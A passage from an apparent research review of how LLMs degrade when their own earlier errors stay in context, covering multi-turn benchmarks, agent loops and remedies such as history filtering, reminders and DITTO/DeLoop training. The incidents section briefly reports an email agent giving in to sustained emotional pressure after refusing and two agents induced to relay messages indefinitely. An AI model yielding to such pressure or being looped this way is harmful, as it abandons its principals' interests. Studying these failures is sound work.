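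The verdicts also depended on what the judge was shown. An earlier version of the paper reports that removing the models' earlier replies lowered judged quality for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 when GPT-5, the judge, was shown the whole conversation, but raised it for all four models when GPT-5 was shown only the users' messages. A judge without the earlier replies may lack the context to interpret a user's follow-up, while one with them may favor answers that continue in the same way. Checking individual verdicts can't settle which of these the judge should be shown.

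The 14 percent figure is based on replies flagged by Claude Haiku 4.5, not by GPT-5. The researchers read some of the flagged replies and confirmed them, but this does not show how many cases Haiku missed. Most replies had no pollution, so even a low error rate could produce many false flags. If Haiku wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean replies, about a third of its 104 flags would be false. The figure is best read as a rough estimate for one model.

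### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Tasks with known answers avoid most of these problems. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took instructions for writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents, and split each one into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house. Later messages add that the friend paid $80,000 and spent $50,000 on repairs, and that the house's value rose by 150 percent. A model that answers before the last piece arrives has to guess the selling price.

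GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. A program scored each answer the tested model proposed, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The researchers ran each conversation ten times with each of 15 models. The table shows the results for mathematics.

| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
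| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 67.3% |

Across all tasks and models, scores were on average 39 percent lower than with the full instruction. The paper also describes this as a drop from 90 to 65 percent, but those figures can't be averages over all six tasks, because even the best model averages only 78 percent with the full instruction.

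Rewording explains little of the loss, since models kept about 95 percent of their original score when all the pieces came in one message. Long-context degradation is also unlikely to be the main cause. Most of the conversations fit within 8,000 tokens, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even with instructions split into only two pieces.

The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Their score in the best tenth of runs fell by 16 percent on average, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model could often still solve the task, but whether it did depended on how the conversation went. We would expect this if early mistakes were hard to undo.

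Laban and colleagues name four causes. Models answer too early and fill the gaps with guesses, rely too much on their earlier wrong answers, neglect the messages in the middle of the conversation, and write long replies that introduce further assumptions. The 39 percent drop includes the effects of all four, so it does not measure the harm from earlier errors alone.

In one variant of the test, the simulated user ended the conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing all the pieces again, so the final message contained everything the model needed. Models did better than without this final message, but still worse than when the same list was the first and only message. The earlier conversation therefore hurt performance somewhat even when the model no longer had to gather information from several messages.

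Huang and colleagues ran 103 of these mathematics conversations with and without the model's earlier replies and checked the final answers against the known solutions. Removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the replies were one cause of the drop. The remaining loss must come from something else, such as having to combine facts from several messages.

In one of these problems, John cuts an 80-foot tree into logs and planks and sells the planks. Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and used its volume in the calculation.

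| New information | With earlier replies | Without earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| The tree is 80 feet tall | 44.2 cubic feet | – |
| 80 percent is usable | 35.4 cubic feet | 64 feet |
| Each log is 4 feet long | 16.3 logs | 16 logs |
| Each log makes 5 planks | 81.5 planks | 80 planks |
| Each plank sells for $1.20 | $97.80 | $96, the right answer |

The model miscalculated the cylinder's volume as 44.2 cubic feet instead of about 43.6 and carried the excess into later turns. The paper blames the invented diameter, but the diameter cancels out when the model divides the usable volume by the volume of a log, so correct arithmetic would have given 16 logs with any diameter. The error is mainly inherited, although the model also missed a chance to correct it when it accepted 16.3 logs.

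In another conversation, GPT-5.2 made an error that did not come from an earlier mistake. The problem asked how much tea there was before a party, given that 10 quarts were left over. The model's earlier reply was correct and included the 6 quarts that one group of students drank. When the user mentioned a second group that drank 32 quarts, the model replaced the 6 quarts with 32 instead of adding the two amounts. It answered 42 quarts (10.5 gallons) instead of 48 quarts (12 gallons).

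The two reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room to make assumptions. The result resembles contextual drag more than the running sum, because each new piece of information can change the whole solution.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that performance drops in multi-turn conversations whether or not the system looks up documents before it answers. For systems that do, it attributes part of the drop to the search, because splitting a question across turns changes which documents the system finds. A wrong answer late in a conversation with such a system may therefore come from poor search results instead of the model's earlier replies.

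### Agent failures that look like self-conditioning

Agent runs have much longer histories than chats, and many failed runs contain repeated mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that another group had annotated and looked for descriptions of an agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run broke down. They estimate that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate was 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world.

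These percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. If an agent failed a quarter of its ALFWorld runs, 48 percent of those failures would be 12 percent of all its runs.

The estimates also depend on how someone interpreted each run. In one WebShop run, the agent was annotated as being in an endless loop of rewording the search and paging through irrelevant results. Its earlier searches may have drawn it into the loop, but it could also have looped simply because no search worked. In an ALFWorld run, an early note left out what the agent had done and seen, which "set a precedent" for the later notes, according to the annotation. A single run can't establish that cause, because it doesn't show whether the later notes would have been better if the early one had been complete. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective, and give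 this as a reason for using a controlled task.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, list "history error accumulation" as one of seven causes of agent failure. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their examples show that the category covers several effects.

| Setting | Example of history error accumulation | What happened |
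|---|---|---|
| Website | A click fails, and the agent keeps repeating it | Repetition, possibly with the same outside cause each time |
| Operating system | A command fails silently, and the agent continues as if it had worked | Inherited error |
| Simulated robot | The agent starts with the wrong subtask and builds on it | Inherited error |
| Database | An early table includes deleted records, and all later analyses use that table | Inherited error |

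All of these examples can be explained without self-conditioning. The categories also overlap, so one failed run can count as a planning error, a forgotten instruction and an accumulated error. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a substantial share of the failures.

An AI judge assigned the categories in this study too. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human experts who labeled the same 40 failed runs reached 0.61, while the judge and one human reached 0.84 on 40 runs. The judge therefore applied the categories much as that person did, but both could have been wrong about the causes. The lower agreement between the two experts suggests that the causes were often debatable.

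Success also fell sharply as tasks became longer, but this is weak evidence that earlier errors caused later ones. For websites and robots, the researchers made longer tasks by joining independent ones, so success would fall even if earlier mistakes didn't affect later ones.

*AgentGym2* (2026), a test of agents in realistic settings, describes a case in which the first error had a more lasting effect. While searching for an answer, an agent relied on information from its training without checking it. After several rounds, it concluded that its wrong answer met all the requirements. The agent's own earlier statements may have reinforced this conclusion. But the answer came from its training, so the agent might have reached it even after a fresh start.

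Long runs are hard to interpret because difficulty, length and earlier errors tend to increase together. Replaying a chat with a different history avoids part of this problem because the user's request stays the same. But removing the model's earlier replies also shortens the context and removes correct information along with the errors.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In one conversation that Huang and colleagues collected, a real user tried to fix a program with GPT-4. The program was a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by combining them, and it was supposed to keep 10. GPT-4 handled the user's requests well for six turns. Then the user reported that the program sometimes ended with only 5 or 7 candidates. GPT-4's first fix left 2, the second left 8 and the third left 2 again. The user gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

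According to Huang and colleagues, the faulty repairs built up in the conversation and kept GPT-4 from reconsidering the program as a whole. The return to 2 candidates fits that account. But GPT-4 also never examined the function that combined the candidates, and that function produced them in pairs. If GPT-4 did not understand the function, it might have failed just as often in a new chat. The conversation ends before the user tries one.

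Wang and colleagues apply their categories to incidents that other researchers recorded with OpenClaw, an agent system that handles email. In one incident, an agent refused a request several times, then gave in to sustained emotional pressure from the user. Wang and colleagues classify this as history error accumulation, but the agent's earlier refusals were correct, so it was not continuing a pattern of its own mistakes. The user's pressure is the more direct explanation.

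In another incident, someone induced two OpenClaw agents to relay messages to each other indefinitely. Each agent's output fed back into the other as input, but the exchange could continue without either agent becoming more likely to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as a planning error because the agents had no rule for when to stop.

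## Which interventions reduce the effect

A remedy can also test what causes the effect. If deleting old mistakes restores a model's accuracy, then either the mistakes or the space they took up did the harm. The natural yardstick is a clean start, meaning the accuracy of the same model with no errors in its context. The share of the loss that a remedy recovers is

(accuracy with the remedy − accuracy with the errors) / (clean-start accuracy − accuracy with the errors)

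If errors lower accuracy from 60 to 20 percent and a remedy raises it to 40, the remedy has recovered half of the loss.

### Showing the model less of its history

A sliding window keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B on the running sum and found that smaller windows let the model stay accurate for longer. A sliding window suits this task because the model needs only the dictionary and the latest total to add the next word's value.

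Keeping only a window of recent context removes old errors but also shortens the context, so any improvement could come from either change or both. Some of it may well come from the shorter context, because there are no errors to remove before the model's first mistake. A window also doesn't remove errors carried forward into the latest total, because that total stays in the context.

In other tasks, the model needs information from the older turns. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many calls to software tools. A run contained a loop if the agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and got the same result. With the full history, 29.0 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a loop. When the agent summarized its history each time it exceeded 4,096 tokens, the figure rose to 57.3 percent. Truncating the history instead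 raised it to 65.3 percent, and the share of tasks solved fell from 31.7 to 18.0 percent.

To find out why, the researchers took 300 of these shortened histories and either kept or deleted the record of the last completed call. The agent immediately repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it. Self-reinforcement would produce the opposite result, since it makes a text more probable when a copy is in context. Many of the extra loops therefore come from missing information. Missing records don't explain all of them, though, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Summaries that listed every past action barely helped, and 52 to 63 percent of those runs still had loops.

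A program that shortens the history therefore has to choose what to drop. For ordinary chats, Huang and colleagues proposed a filter that selectively drops the model's earlier replies. A fixed rule is risky because, when they replayed real conversations without any of the model's earlier replies, some models gave better answers and others gave worse ones.

### Cleaning up a failed draft

Cheng and colleagues had the model clean up a failed draft before using it as context. In one method, the model revised the draft, then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the other, it wrote a plan without seeing the draft, picked out the correct steps in the draft that fitted the plan, then solved the problem with only those steps in its context. The final prompt did not ask the model to inspect the draft, so the fair comparison is with a wrong draft shown without that instruction.

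| Model and problem set | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3% | 39.8% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 70.6% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |

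In the Game of 24, filtering brought all six models tested to within about 3 points of a clean start. Filtering also beat revision for all six models on both multiple-choice sets, but revision did better for five of the six on the HMMT 2024 competition problems.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that revision often fails because the draft misleads the model during revision, whereas filtering relies on a plan that the draft did not influence. Filtering should also remove the draft's wrong final answer, which may matter most on multiple-choice questions. Removing the faulty content often worked where labeling the draft as wrong had not, which suggests that the content itself causes much of the harm, even when the model has been told it is faulty.

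The filtering step gave inconsistent results, however. When the number of filtered drafts increased from one to two, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 58.4 to 31.7 percent on GPQA but rose from 39.1 to 66.9 percent on MMLU.

Revision takes two calls to the model and filtering takes three, with more for each additional draft. Deleting the draft takes one call and, by definition, gives the same accuracy as starting without a draft. Filtering is therefore worth the extra calls only if drafts often contain something useful, and these tests included only wrong drafts. Nemotron-32B still scored 92.0 percent on HMMT 2025 with a filtered draft, compared with 80.4 percent without a draft. The failed drafts may have contained good ideas, or the extra calls may have helped by themselves.

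### Stating the correct value

A program that tracks the state of a task can also include it in the model's input. In the ledger experiment, Serval planted a wrong count, and a reminder of the true count before each message corrected it within two steps. A later experiment was harder because irrelevant text came before every message.

| Added before each message | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
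|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |

The reminder added about 16 tokens to a context of about 6,700, and the neutral text shows that the extra tokens alone did not help. But the program had to keep repeating the reminder. When Serval gave it once, just after the first error, the counter stayed right until the end in only 4 of the 15 runs that had an error. In 5 runs it never returned to the true count, and in 4 it recovered but later went wrong again.

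These results show that a model can follow a correct value even when its own wrong answers are still in the context. Supplying the correct value mainly fixes inherited errors, and counting is too easy a task to show whether it also reduces self-conditioning. In Pakhomov and colleagues' work, database agents also did better with a correcting note than with a rewritten history.

Serval's reminder came from a program that always had the true count, which made the model's own count unnecessary. In practice, the method fits tasks whose state a database or an ordinary program can track. Other additions that looked helpful made some results worse. For example, a list of the codes already seen reduced errors in recognizing duplicates, but the counter then failed in all 20 runs.

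### Asking the model to check itself

Without an outside source for the true value, the model has to find its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up all the earlier words again.

Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, did better at first when they checked their earlier totals. But the checks made each turn much longer, so the models ran out of context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The early gain suggests that correcting old totals can interrupt self-conditioning, at least while the checks fit in the context.

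The checks hardly improved the Qwen3 thinking models. These models had shown no self-conditioning in the earlier test, so there was little for the checks to fix. They also overthought the task and made new arithmetic mistakes during the checks. A full check at turn 100 requires 100 additions. If each addition is right 99 percent of the time, the full check has no mistakes only 37 percent of the time. Running a full check at every turn would take 5,050 additions over 100 turns, compared with 100 for the task itself.

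### Training against repetition

Xu and colleagues, who developed the repeated-sentence test, also designed a training method called DITTO. They repeated a sentence many times and trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. The loss for each token is

−ln(1 − |*p*ₙ − λ*p*ₙ₋₁|)

Here *p*ₙ is the token's probability in copy *n*, *p*ₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The loss is zero when *p*ₙ is exactly λ times *p*ₙ₋₁. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the token had a probability of 0.4 in the previous copy, the target is 0.2, and a model that gives the token 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Training treats *p*ₙ₋₁ as fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by making the earlier copy more probable.

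DITTO reduces repetition by countering the rise in a sentence's probability each time it is repeated, which supports the view that this rise helps cause loops. Hiding every repeated phrase during training made models worse at predicting human text. DITTO should do less harm because it targets repeated sentences, and people seldom repeat whole sentences in a row.

Chen and colleagues point out that such a penalty discourages an action without providing an alternative. Their method, also called DeLoop, takes the alternative from the agent's later behavior. In one run, an agent kept searching for an unvisited server and getting the same answer until it marked that server as visited. DeLoop treats the repeated search as the rejected action and the marking as the preferred one, and pairs both with the history just before the repeated search. It needs no human labels or information about whether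 the run succeeded.

They then train the agent by direct preference optimization, which uses the loss

−ln σ(β ln(*r*₊) − β ln(*r*₋))

The ratio *r* is an action's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, with *r*₊ for the preferred action and *r*₋ for the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two ratios. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers used 8,000 pairs from the model's own runs.

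| Qwen3-8B on CodeGym | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summarized history | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summarized, with exact repeats blocked | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Summarized, after training on its own pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Summarized, with pairs from other tasks added | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Training the model on its own pairs reduced loops to far below the level with the full history, but recovered only 0.8 of the 6.6 points of task success lost to summarizing. For this model, loops therefore mainly wasted steps and were not the main reason for failure. Larger models gained more, with success rising from 45.1 to 52.3 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7 to 44.8 percent for Qwen3-32B.

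Loops may have become less common partly because runs were shorter, which left fewer chances to repeat a call. But the agent also became less inclined to repeat calls. When a program blocked repeated calls, the untrained agent still tried to make one in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. After training, it tried in 13.6 percent. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call lowered the loop rate from 57.3 to 15.0 percent, so discouraging repetition gives much of the benefit even without an alternative action.

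### Training a model to start afresh

GPT-OSS-20B often failed even after correctly rejecting a draft, so Cheng and colleagues trained it to act on its own judgment of the draft. They built 40,000 examples with a wrong draft and 40,000 with a correct one. When the draft was wrong, the model's reasoning found the error, and the solution that followed was one the same model had written without seeing any draft. When the draft was correct, the reasoning confirmed it and the model reused the answer.

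| Problem set | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

The training recovered about two thirds of the loss on AIME 2024, but only 6 to 22 percent on the other sets. It also lowered the model's score by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct. On three of the four sets, the trained model did worse with a correct draft than the original model did with no draft. The trained model seems to have learned to use drafts less in general, although half of its training examples taught it to reuse good ones.

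Whether the training raises average accuracy depends on how many drafts are correct. It would raise accuracy on AIME 2024 if fewer than about half of the drafts were correct, on both HMMT sets if fewer than about 19 percent were, and on AIME 2025 if fewer than 7 percent were.

When the trained model correctly rejected a draft on AIME 2024, it scored 52.9 percent, about the same as when it started clean. Counting only correct rejections inflates the score, but before training the model scored just 28.5 percent by the same measure. This suggests that a large part of the earlier loss came from the model failing to start over after it spotted the error.

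Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised accuracy after a wrong draft by just 2 to 5 points. A reward for the final answer does not directly train a model to abandon a bad approach.

### Training with wrong answers in the history

Reinforcement learning was more effective in *Pigeonholing*, which put wrong answers into the training prompts and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. The idea is related to scheduled sampling, which mixes a model's own output into its training text. The researchers trained three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on either science questions or questions about what people believe and intend, and also tested them on other question sets.

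The paper reports gains of 43 percent when the wrong answers came from the assistant and 60 percent when they came from the user. These are relative gains in accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, not shares of the lost accuracy. After three wrong assistant replies, the published scores average 41 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 56 percent with the intervention, a relative gain of 38 percent rather than the reported 43. After a wrong suggestion from the user, accuracy rose from 33 to 52 percent, which matches the reported 60 percent gain.

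The trained models' 56 percent is close to the 55 percent that the three models averaged before any training, without errors in the context. This isn't clear evidence of a full recovery, because the training also taught them the kinds of question in the test. Compared with its original accuracy without errors in the context, Gemma-2-2B ended far higher, at 55 percent instead of 41, while both Qwen models stayed 3 to 5 points below theirs.

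The models may also have learned the shortcut of avoiding any earlier answer, even a correct one. After training with planted errors, Gemma-2-2B answered 33.8 percent of the GPQA questions correctly when the context contained three wrong replies, but only 14.1 percent on a first attempt with no earlier replies. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the rest would score 33.3 percent.

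The benefit mostly disappeared when the models had to work with their own mistakes. The researchers let each model try a question three times without telling it whether its answers were right. Models trained with planted errors did at most 2 points better than those trained without them in five of six comparisons, and 8 points better in the sixth. According to the paper, the training restores abilities that a misleading context suppresses but does not make a model better at solving problems. A planted error can appear on a question the model would otherwise answer correctly, whereas its own errors tend to come on questions it finds hard.
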